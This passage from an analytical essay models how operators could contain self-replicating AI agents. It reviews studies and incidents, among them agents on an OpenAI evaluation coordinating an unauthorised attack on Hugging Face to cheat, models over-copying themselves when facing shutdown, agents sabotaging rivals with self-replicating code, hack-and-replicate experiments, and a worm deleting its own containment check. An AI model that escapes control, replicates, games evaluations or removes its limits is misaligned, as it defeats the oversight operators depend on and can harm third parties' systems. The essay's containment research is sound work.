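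How well the work divides is the most important assumption for purging. Crawley and Tanaka work through three alternatives, with illustrative numbers:

| Useful work as the group grows | Sizes at which the group grows | Share removed that stops growth at any size |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | above 463 | 100% |
| More slowly than its size (N^0.72) | above 1,714 | 100% |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | above 550 | 23.3% |
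| Rises, then falls because of congestion | 761 to 2,610 | 20.6% |

(The last column is own calculation, with κ = 1.)

If work levels off, the success rate levels off too, at about 23 percent. A removal rate of 25 percent then contains a group of any size, whereas in the main version it only moves the threshold to 2,900. Congestion makes purging easier still, but Crawley and Tanaka point out that this version applies only if the agents can't avoid getting in each other's way. If surplus agents can sit idle or form separate groups, work levels off instead of falling.

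### Evidence that larger groups succeed more often

Crawley and Tanaka have no direct measurements of how p(N) changes with the size of a group trying to add agents, so they use results from related tasks. The closest is SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI published results for its GPT-5.6 model with one, four and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka's fits give collaboration gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the gains range from 0.113 to 0.328.

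Each of these fits uses only three group sizes, so many other curves would match the same points. Even if the formula is right, the gains from SEC-Bench Pro would put the threshold in the example anywhere between 88 and about 1,800 agents (own calculation).

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups on a different kind of task. The agents had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, without a central coordinator. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31 percent with one agent to 28.78 percent with 128. For one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.89 percent with one agent to 50.94 percent with 128 and 55.06 percent with 1,024. Treating this share as a success rate gives a collaboration gain for pandoc of about 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 from there to 1,024 (own calculation). Adding agents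 beyond 128 still helped, but each doubling helped less than the formula predicts.

Some of the apparent benefit of working in groups comes from using more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies that compared groups of agents with single ones. A group beat a single agent making one attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated attempts or similar budgets.

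This objection seriously weakens claims about teamwork but is less damaging to the threshold, because each new agent adds computation. Suppose each agent has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way to add agents, and one discovery is enough for all of them. About 223 agents then have a 20 percent chance of success with no teamwork beyond announcing the result (own calculation). However, the chances may be far from independent if the agents all run on the same model and fail at the same step.

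Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information if no agent has useful private evidence beyond what they all share. Agents on different machines may well have such evidence, but most question-answering tests don't capture this.

Other experiments found that larger groups coordinate badly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group of agents running OpenAI's o3-mini from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from about 103 to 187, but a measure of the group's efficiency fell from 95 to 47 percent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that communication overhead grows faster than the number of agents. Tanaka's own laboratory studied a task that does not divide smoothly, the Flag Game, in which each agent sees a small piece of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Accuracy began to fall beyond about 16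 agents, according to Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won't Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds*.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from such data that extra agents mainly add speed and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly or stops. A threshold could still exist with shrinking benefits. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the gains are already very small, and they only have to raise success from 10 to 20 percent, so there would be a threshold unless success levels off below 20 percent.

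A threshold could also arise simply because larger groups work faster, but this effect is absent from the model, which keeps τ fixed. On pandoc, Zhan and colleagues found that 128 agents passed 30 percent of the tests within half an hour, while eight agents took an hour and a half. If a larger group needs half as long per attempt and the operator removes agents at the same hourly rate, the share removed per attempt falls from 20 to about 10.6 percent. A group that succeeds in 11 percent of attempts would then grow (own calculation).

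Companies already run groups of agents far larger than those in the published security tests. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work involved 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI collected the most useful ideas from different groups and passed them on. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem in about 50 hours.

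These results show that very large groups can do useful work together, but OpenAI did not report how a smaller group would have done on the same problem with the same computing power. Large groups have also been used outside OpenAI and outside mathematics. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes more than 1,000 agents building a prototype operating system over eight days.

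Crawley and Tanaka emphasise the gap between these 10,000 agents and the 16 in OpenAI's published security results. In their example, success would rise from 10 percent with 16 agents to 28 percent with 10,000 (own calculation). This figure is unreliable because it extrapolates across a factor of 625, but a test of 16 agents can't rule it out.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, many on tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. They report in *Brief independent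 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents coordinated the work, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The attack also supports the idea that one agent's success can enable many others to succeed. After one agent's discovery on 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

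This is the best evidence so far that cooperation helps with the kind of task that could let agents multiply. It doesn't provide a value for β, because there was no smaller group to compare with. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes some agents blocking each other's work and others refusing to take part. Wijk and colleagues warn that their heavy reliance on AI agents to read the records may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

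The incident is much weaker evidence about replication. The number of agents on the board rose because OpenAI launched more runs and because agents that were already running discovered the board. Crawley and Tanaka count the recruitment of a running system as an addition, so by their definition the population grew. But OpenAI had started the agents that joined, so we can infer little from this growth about how many new agents the group could have started and kept running by itself. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs. If the group had been able to start its own replacements, it might have recovered.

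OpenAI had already accidentally removed an earlier message board. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, and the security team rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. By 8 July agents had a new board. Another team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people leading the response in July didn't know how important this was. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after a security alert on 19 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

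The outage suggests that large groups are easier to notice, but noticing them didn't lead OpenAI to remove them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The incident also shows that keeping groups small by isolating agents depends heavily on enforcement, since OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents.

### Enlarging populations gradually

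Crawley and Tanaka propose *population pacing*, in which laboratories increase the number of agents step by step while measuring what larger groups can do. In a controlled environment, a laboratory would measure how often groups of each size succeed at tasks such as gaining access to computers. It would also estimate how many more agents a success could support and how quickly defenders would remove them. The laboratory would use these figures to estimate the threshold, then keep its deployments below it.

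The laboratory would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners. If the 16 agents in the example succeeded 15 percent of the time instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90 (own calculation).

Measuring the threshold accurately would be difficult. If the true success rate of the 16 agents were 8 percent, the threshold would be 868, and at 12 percent it would be 244. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take about 860 test runs. Testing whether larger groups do better is even harder when the groups are similar in size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 16 and 32 agents, a laboratory would need about 3,300 runs with each group size (own calculation).

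Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 runs at each size and less than half as many agents in total (own calculation). Larger steps are therefore more informative, but they bring the test closer to the size at which the population could start to grow, so the environment has to be secure before the test begins. A good fit up to 256 agents wouldn't show whether the gains continue, level off or reverse at 10,000. A laboratory that doesn't want to rely on extrapolation can't assume that a group larger than any it has tested is safe.

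## What counts as one agent when agents run on language models

A threshold of 463 agents is useful only if the people applying it agree on what to count. The growth models treat agents as separate, identical individuals that each start once and disappear permanently when removed. An agent built on a language model has less clear boundaries. OpenClaw, for example, sends text to a language model, usually on another company's servers, and acts on the replies. A few files describe the character the model should adopt and record what has happened so far. Ten OpenClaw agents can share a model, a paying account and even the same files, and differ only in what they are currently doing.

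In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. The grove may be the largest organism on Earth, and felling one trunk leaves the rest standing. With an AI system, the individual could be one conversation, the model behind all the conversations, or a family of successive models. Kulveit is mainly interested in how people reason about AI, but which of these counts as the individual also determines what a purge has to remove.

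### Weights, instances, software and files

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into model parameters, text and memory, tools, and the workflow that connects them. For containment, it is more useful to distinguish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a running instance, the surrounding software, and the files that hold an agent's instructions and memory.

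A model's weights take far more storage and time to copy than the text that distinguishes one agent from another. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, in *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), points out that most worry about self-replication has focused on weights, which take up about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters. Only about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest of the software. Over a slow, 10-megabit-per-second connection, the weights would take nine days to send and the text 0.04 seconds (own calculation).

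| | What copying it costs | What removing it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About a terabyte, plus specialised hardware to run them | Ends every agent that depends on that set of weights, including useful ones |
| Running instance | One request to start it, then payment for use | Ends one agent's current work, but its files may start it again |
| Surrounding software | A free download, if it is open source | Stops the agents on that machine until somebody reinstalls it |
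| Instructions and memory | About 50 kilobytes | Prevents a restart with the same character and memory, if no other copy exists |

Removing only the instance or only the files can leave an agent able to continue. An OpenClaw agent reads its identity file at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. If the session ends but the file remains, the next session will read it. Deleting the file probably doesn't stop a session that has already read it, and an agent that still has the text could write the file again.

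One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argued that an OpenClaw agent is a whole system of code, memory and prompts, so "personality" is the wrong word for what replicates. The author replied that the name was meant to emphasise how little has to be copied. Another commenter observed that an agent can rewrite its instructions at will but probably can't retrain a leading model, which limits the characters it can adopt. Both objections seem right to me, but neither means that copying is harder.

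The 50 kilobytes are useless without a model to process them. In the replication experiments in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an agent that ran on its own copy of an open model needed four graphics processors, while an agent that called a company's model over the internet needed none. A cluster with 16 graphics processors can therefore hold at most four agents that run their own models (own calculation), but the number of processors does not limit agents that call a remote model. The limit on those agents has to apply to the account that pays for the model.

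Agents are also hard to count because they can start and end instances as needed. One commenter suggests that they might merge instances too, so that reproduction is no longer a distinct event. If 50 instances run for an hour, pool their notes in one file and then end, the population appears to crash although nothing has been lost. A budget in dollars or computing time avoids this problem, because 50 instances for one hour use about as much as one instance for 50 hours. Uncertainty about what counts as one agent therefore favours resource limits, since an operator can measure what the agents use without having to decide what to remove, as a purge requires.

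### When one act removes every copy

Agents that share an account or a model provider can all end together. Suppose each agent makes a copy with probability c = 0.5 per period, and there is a 0.2 chance per period that somebody closes the account on which all of them depend. Expected numbers grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, exactly as they do when the operator finds each agent separately with probability 0.2. The outcomes are very different:

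| Starting from one agent | Removed separately | Removed all together |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of expected numbers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance that any remain after 20 periods | 63% | 1.2% |
| Average number after 20 periods, if any remain | 61 | 3,325 |
| Chance of surviving indefinitely | 62.5% | 0 |

(Own calculation.)

With a shared account, the average describes almost no actual case, because it combines a large chance of zero with a small chance of thousands. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, found the same pattern in simulated populations of 100 whose members all went through good and bad periods together. In some settings, the mean population grew exponentially while almost every population died out, because a few exceptional survivors raised the mean.

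If the goal is extinction, shared dependence greatly helps purging, because any positive chance of closing the account is enough, however fast the agents copy. It does much less to limit total harm. In this example, the expected running time before the account closes is infinite, because each period adds 1.2 times as much as the one before. It would be finite only if the chance of closure exceeded c/(1 + c), here one-third, the same condition as in the basic model. A cap keeps it finite even when the chance of closure is lower. With at most 20 agents and a 0.2 chance of closure, the expected total is at most 100 agent-periods (own calculation).

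The advantage also disappears quickly if the agents have a second account. Suppose each of two accounts has a separate 0.2 chance of closing per period, and agents on a surviving account can replace the other one before the next period. The agents are then eliminated only if both accounts close in the same period, so their chance of lasting 20 periods rises from 1.2 percent with one account to 44 percent with two. With three accounts it is 85 percent (own calculation). Okabe and colleagues also note that survival improves considerably when members disperse to places with different histories.

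The number of accounts or providers agents can use is therefore a central question, and it came up several times in the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*. A commenter warned that model providers could not stop an agent that could switch providers or fall back on a model running locally. eggsyntax agreed that this would eventually be a problem but expected the first such agents to depend on a few companies, because open models were still poor at long tasks. Those companies would then be well placed to intervene. This argument is weaker now because the best open models have overtaken the closed models of early 2026.

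A provider also has to recognise the agents among its ordinary customers and decide to act. Closing an account is quick, but it stops the account's useful agents as well as its harmful ones. The 0.2 in the example mostly reflects how often people decide to act, and better software may do little to raise it.

### Copies that make the same choices

Even with separate accounts, copies of one model may not act independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents playing a repeated game all stopped cooperating in the same round. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because of their different histories and underlying models. Anderson, in *Lessons from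 Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misaligned behaviour may also be correlated across instances.

Whether agents decide separately or alike can determine whether a purge eventually eliminates them. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.3, expected numbers grow by 5 percent per period. If 1,000 agents decide separately whether to copy, the population is practically certain to survive. If they all decide alike, every agent makes a copy in half of the periods and none does in the other half. The population multiplies by 1.4 in a period with copying and by 0.7 in a period without copying. One of each leaves 98 percent of the original number, so the population eventually dies out, even though its expected size still grows by 5 percent per period. However, it has roughly a two-in-three chance of growing at least tenfold first (own calculation).

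Identical choices thus help purging to reach extinction but make large surges more likely, and a cap is the natural protection against a surge.

Correlation also undermines a strategy that one commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected agents to use. An agent with enough money for about 500 million tokens (the units of text model providers charge for) could give it all to one copy, or give 100 copies enough for five million tokens each. If one copy loses its money to a scam, the other 99 can carry on, unless the same scam catches them all. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of being fooled, at least one of 100 independent copies will almost certainly survive, but 100 copies that react identically have a 50 percent chance of failing together (own calculation). A total budget is unaffected either way, because the copies' shares still add up to 500 million tokens.

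Agents can also change their copies deliberately. The same commenter expected agents to consider what changes would help them operate better and then start a copy with those changes. Some agents in such a population are harder to find, and a purge leaves them behind. The commenter compared this to antibiotic resistance and concluded that people should not start an intervention unless they are reasonably sure it will stop every replicator within its reach.

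That advice goes too far. Suppose a purge eliminates 90 percent of a population that grows by 20 percent per period. If the survivors are no harder to remove than the others, the purge sets the population back by almost 13 periods (own calculation) and prevents the harm the eliminated agents would have done. The warning applies when copies inherit the traits that helped their parents escape. Deliberate variation makes purging harder, but a limit that the agents cannot alter still applies to every version of them.

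### Stored and scheduled agents

A population of agents can also return after its running members are all gone. Files on a disk use almost no computing resources, and a scheduled task can start an agent from them a week later. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a malware family. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year Emotet was spreading again.

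Biologists have studied a similar problem in seeds. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* gives a simple explanation of a model by Cohen, in which every seed that germinates in a bad year dies without offspring, while some of the seeds that stay dormant survive to the next year. A plant whose seeds all germinate at once does best in good years but dies out in the first bad one.

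A sweep that removes every running agent but no stored files is like a bad year. Suppose again that such a sweep has a 0.2 chance of happening each period and that running agents have c = 0.5. If all the agents are running, they are certain to die out eventually. If half of the population is always in storage, it multiplies by 1.25 in an ordinary period and by 0.5 in a period with a sweep. Its long-run growth is then about 4 percent per period (own calculation).

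*A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* (Blath, Hermann and Slowik, 2020) compares populations with and without dormant members, accounting for the resources needed to produce them. In the basic model, where conditions are constant, dormancy can delay but not prevent the extinction of a population that would die out without it. When conditions alternate randomly between good and bad, dormancy can determine whether a population grows or dies out. This suggests that an operator should search steadily instead of alternating between large sweeps and long pauses.

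Stored agents are a worse problem than seeds, however, because storing a file doesn't require an agent to give up a copy. Files can reverse a population's decline even under a steady search. At c = 0.5 and d = 0.4, expected numbers normally fall by 10 percent per period, but they grow if more than one in six removed agents later restart from their files. At one in four, the effective removal rate drops from 40 to 30 percent, and numbers grow by 5 percent per period if the restarts are immediate. A delay slows the growth but doesn't change the threshold (own calculation).

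A lack of activity is also not good evidence that the agents are gone. If a single stored agent has a 5 percent chance of restarting in each period, there is a 36 percent chance that it won't restart within 20 periods. An operator would have to wait 59 periods for a 95 percent chance of seeing it restart (own calculation).

Purging is less effective against dormant agents unless the operator also deletes their files and cancels their scheduled tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that resetting an ordinary agent returns it to its original state, but an agent that rewrites its own memory or tools can carry a harmful change into later sessions. The operator then has to identify an earlier version of the files that was still sound and restore it.

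Dormancy weakens some limits too. A scheduled restart of Claude Code, for instance, receives a new spending allowance. A total budget still works if every restart draws on what is left of the original sum. A cap on the number of agents running at once also still works, although it does not remove stored agents.

### How circumstances change the creation probability

The basic model gives every agent a fixed probability of copying itself. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the task changes that probability. They ran 18 language models, three of them both with and without an explicit reasoning step, which made 21 configurations. They tested each configuration ten times on each of two tasks. None of the instructions mentioned replication. The agents ran on Kubernetes, software that companies use to manage many copies of a service, and had the access needed to start more copies of themselves.

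In the load-balancing task, the agent had to handle a surge of requests, and three copies in total were enough to do so. In the other task, an automated process gradually shut down copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Zhang and colleagues measured the *overuse rate*, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required.

| Model | Overuse when balancing load | Overuse when facing shutdown |
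|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32b, without reasoning | 100% | 70% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 configurations overused copies in at least half of the trials on one task or the other, but only Qwen3-32b without reasoning did so on both (own calculation). A laboratory that tested only load balancing would have classed Claude Sonnet 4 among the safest models and Qwen-2.5-72b among the most dangerous, and it would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had tested only the shutdown task.

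A model's success at copying itself was a poor predictor of overuse. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both copied themselves in every load-balancing trial, but Claude made exactly two new copies each time, while Qwen made 6.6 on average. Zhang and colleagues also total the copies for the shutdown task, but the total is zero for several models that did make copies, so the overuse rates are the more reliable comparison.

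With ten trials per task, small differences mean little. An agent that overuses copies a quarter of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of never doing so in ten trials (own calculation). The models date from 2025 or earlier. The shutdown task isn't clear evidence of self-preservation, because the agents had instructions to keep the service running and making extra copies was a clumsy way to obey. For containment, though, the agents' motive matters less than how many copies they make.

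That effect differs between the tasks. Copying relieves excess load, which removes the reason to copy further. But an agent facing shutdown has a new reason to copy after each removal, and a purge resembles this situation. At d = 0.4, expected numbers fall only while c is below two-thirds. If c is 0.5 until agents notice the removals and then rises to 0.7, a decline of 10 percent per period becomes growth of 2 percent under the same purge (own calculation). An operator can compensate by removing agents faster, or by ending them all at once before any can respond.

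Zhang and colleagues also tried telling agents in the load-balancing task not to consume any cluster resources. This cut the share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself from 90 to 20 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share from 100 percent to zero. Qwen3-32b without reasoning still copied itself in 90 percent of trials. The researchers praise the Claude models for stopping altogether, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial, though it never made more copies than the task required. When they also told agents that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. That difference is too small to support their conclusion that survival pressure overrides constraints.

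A written prohibition therefore does not limit resources. It lowers the creation probability, c, of agents that comply, by an amount that varies from model to model. A limit that the surrounding system enforces gives the same bound whatever the value of c, so enforced limits are the better choice when c changes.

### Agents with conflicting goals

Newer models have also released self-replicating code without being asked. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2026, three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to convert a program on a shared machine, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

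Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own with increasingly aggressive malicious software, some of which replicated itself. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, often after the agents had apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or were unresolved when time ran out. Greater capability also had a drawback, since agents running on Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

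Anthropic doesn't report how often the self-replicating code appeared, so the tests give no estimate of c. But they show that a conflict between ordinary instructions can raise c from almost zero. In effect, each agent was also trying to remove the other two agents' work, and the agents responded by making their own work harder to remove.

Each test episode began and ended with three agents, however much code they released, so a cap on the number of agents would not have been triggered. Removal would have had to cover both the agents and the code, because the code would have kept running without the agents, and the agents could have replaced any code that was deleted. Limiting what each agent could change on the shared machine would have addressed both the agents and the code, as would checking for incompatible instructions before the agents started.

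Limits can also provoke agents into flooding a system with requests. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to share a job queue with a fixed capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it up to 30 automatic requests per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The capacity limit held, whereas a fixed approval rate of the kind Takashita modelled would have let more requests through as their number grew.

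## Agents that obtain resources outside the operator's control

The capacity limit in Anthropic's queue test held because Anthropic ran the queue. A total budget likewise works only where somebody can enforce it. An agent that copies itself onto someone else's computer uses that person's processor and electricity, and none of that counts against the operator's budget. How well a budget contains agents therefore depends on whether they can get copies running on machines the operator doesn't control.

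### Copying onto a machine the agent may already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether agents could copy themselves to a machine they had been given access to, which is easier than gaining that access themselves. At Fudan University in Shanghai, they put 32 language models into the same agent software and ran ten trials per model, telling the agent to replicate itself on the target machine. A trial succeeded if a separate copy ran on the target, answered requests and could do what the original could. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in at least one trial. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

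The copies had to be able to run without their parent, so removing the parent would not stop them. Pan and colleagues therefore mainly used models that anyone can download, because a company that controls a model could switch it off for the parent and its copies alike. Ten trials per model are again too few to show that a system cannot replicate itself.

In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute got a less alarming result with RepliBench, which separately tests the skills that replication requires. The seven leading models it tested were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access. Pan and colleagues' agents did succeed in setting up copies, perhaps because their test machines were simpler.

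Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they reviewed on it conflict. They use the label to grade the evidence, not to estimate how likely replication is. The label is also out of date, because their review covers systems only up to mid-2025 and the agents in the 2026 experiments had to break into their targets first.

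### Copying onto a machine the agent has to break into

Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, ran more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent on one machine received the address of a second machine, which had a single planted weakness and no other defences. The agent had to break in, install a language model together with the agent software, and get the new model to answer requests (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

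| Model | Released | Working copies, excluding runs in which the agent refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (downloadable) | – | 9 of 47 (19%) |
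| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The increase from 6 to 81 percent took nine months. However, only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

Refusals also matter for containment, because an agent that refuses makes no copy. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7 percent (own calculation). But the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how Palisade worded the task. Anyone with a downloadable model can also retrain it to refuse less.

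Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of attempts at the second step and 6 percent at the third, against different weaknesses. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Palisade stopped it there. Such a chain is therefore possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often a chain would fail.

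The main objection is that the test targets were too weakly defended. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected agents to achieve far less in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes, which is hard to miss on a network where people are watching for it. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so the transfer alone may not look suspicious. They accept the wider point about defences and note that real web applications rarely expose login details as their targets did. Few internet-facing servers have processors powerful enough to run the model, and they expect finding such servers to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

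Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the researchers told the agents to reproduce, so the agents did not decide to do it themselves. The experiments therefore measure whether an agent can copy itself when it tries, but the creation probability also depends on how often it tries.

### What doubling every 53 minutes would require

Palisade also built a simulator of an outbreak, in which one agent becomes about 13,000 in 12 hours. That implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. By the half-life rule, purging works only if it removes half of all copies within that time, so the average copy must last less than 76 minutes (own calculation). Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

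Palisade calls the simulated growth an upper limit because the simulated agents never run out of targets. Real agents soon would, since at the same pace the copies would outnumber the people on Earth after about 29 hours (own calculation).

The success rate behind the figure also looks too high for agents that copy themselves. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every agent tries once every 45 minutes and 81 percent of attempts succeed, one agent becomes about 13,300 in 12 hours, almost exactly the simulator's number. Opus 4.6 achieved the 81 percent rate, but its copies ran Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds much less often.

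| Success rate per attempt | Doubling time | Agents after 12 hours, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 53 minutes | 13,300 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.8 hours | 96 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first step) | 3 hours | 16 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third step) | 9 hours | 2 or 3 |

(Own calculation, with unlimited targets and one attempt per agent every 45 minutes.)

If the founder ran on Opus 4.6 and all its descendants on Qwen3.5-122B at 19 percent, there would be about 66 agents after 12 hours (own calculation). A defender would still have to work fast to find half the copies within three hours, but a company's security team could do it if it were on duty.

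This reassurance may not last. The best downloadable models have now overtaken the closed models of early 2026, so an agent might copy its own model at roughly Opus 4.6's rate. But the strongest open models also need much more hardware, so fewer machines could run them.

### A worm that had to search a network

In Palisade's tests, each agent knew which machine to attack. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues instead released a worm into an isolated imitation of a company network for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study led from the University of Toronto. The network had 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and the researchers gave each one at least one common weakness. The worm used a downloadable 2025 model that runs on a single graphics processor.

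In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself onto an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations. The worm succeeded in 44 percent of its attempts to take over a machine, but once it was in, it copied itself 88 percent of the time. Guan and colleagues had given it special tools for copying because the model kept making mistakes without them.

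The low success rate for break-ins slowed the worm but did not stop it, because its copies were persistent agents and could try again.

Going from one agent to about 21 in a week means the number doubled every 38 hours on average (own calculation). The early spread was probably faster, since the supply of uninfected machines shrank over time, but the average is still much slower than doubling every 53 minutes. A security team that found half of the copies each day might well have contained the worm, provided it also repaired the weaknesses, because the worm could retake a cleaned machine. The researchers deliberately left out features for hiding the worm, which would make detection easier, but a criminal would probably add them.

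Guan and colleagues say that the worm has no single point of failure, but their further claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise it is too strong. Only five of the 33 machines stood for computers with their own graphics processors. Copies on the other 28 could not run a model and had to send their questions to a machine that could. Disconnecting the five with graphics processors, along with any outside machine that supplied the model, would have left the remaining copies unable to plan anything. Purging takes much less work if it starts with the scarce machines that the other copies depend on.

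Guan and colleagues served the model from a shared pool in the main runs to save hardware, so those runs do not directly test whether an agent can obtain resources outside the operator's control. They warn that the pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single machine. In separate tests with real graphics processors, the worm installed a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

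The study also gives an example of why a limit must be out of the agents' reach. The researchers had built in a check to stop the worm from running outside the test network. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that on some machines a bug in the check made new copies crash, and the worm deleted the check and tried again. The experiment stayed contained because the machines hosting the virtual network blocked outgoing traffic, and the worm had no access to those controls.

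### Small models on household devices

Few homes have a graphics processor that could run a model like Palisade's, but many have cheap connected devices with poor security. In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether small models could use these devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments.

In the first test, Anthropic linked 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and split one model across them. They produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly 34,000 a day (own calculation). In the second, a model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. The third used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, all deliberately left open. An agent running on GLM-5.2, a downloadable model of more than a terabyte, spread to all eight devices in four of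 five trials and to seven in the other.

In this third test, GLM-5.2 was far too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other open models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have ended the spread, whereas Anthropic warns that a household replicator would have no central point to switch off. By the definition used here, the small models on the eight devices weren't copies, because they could not have started others by themselves.

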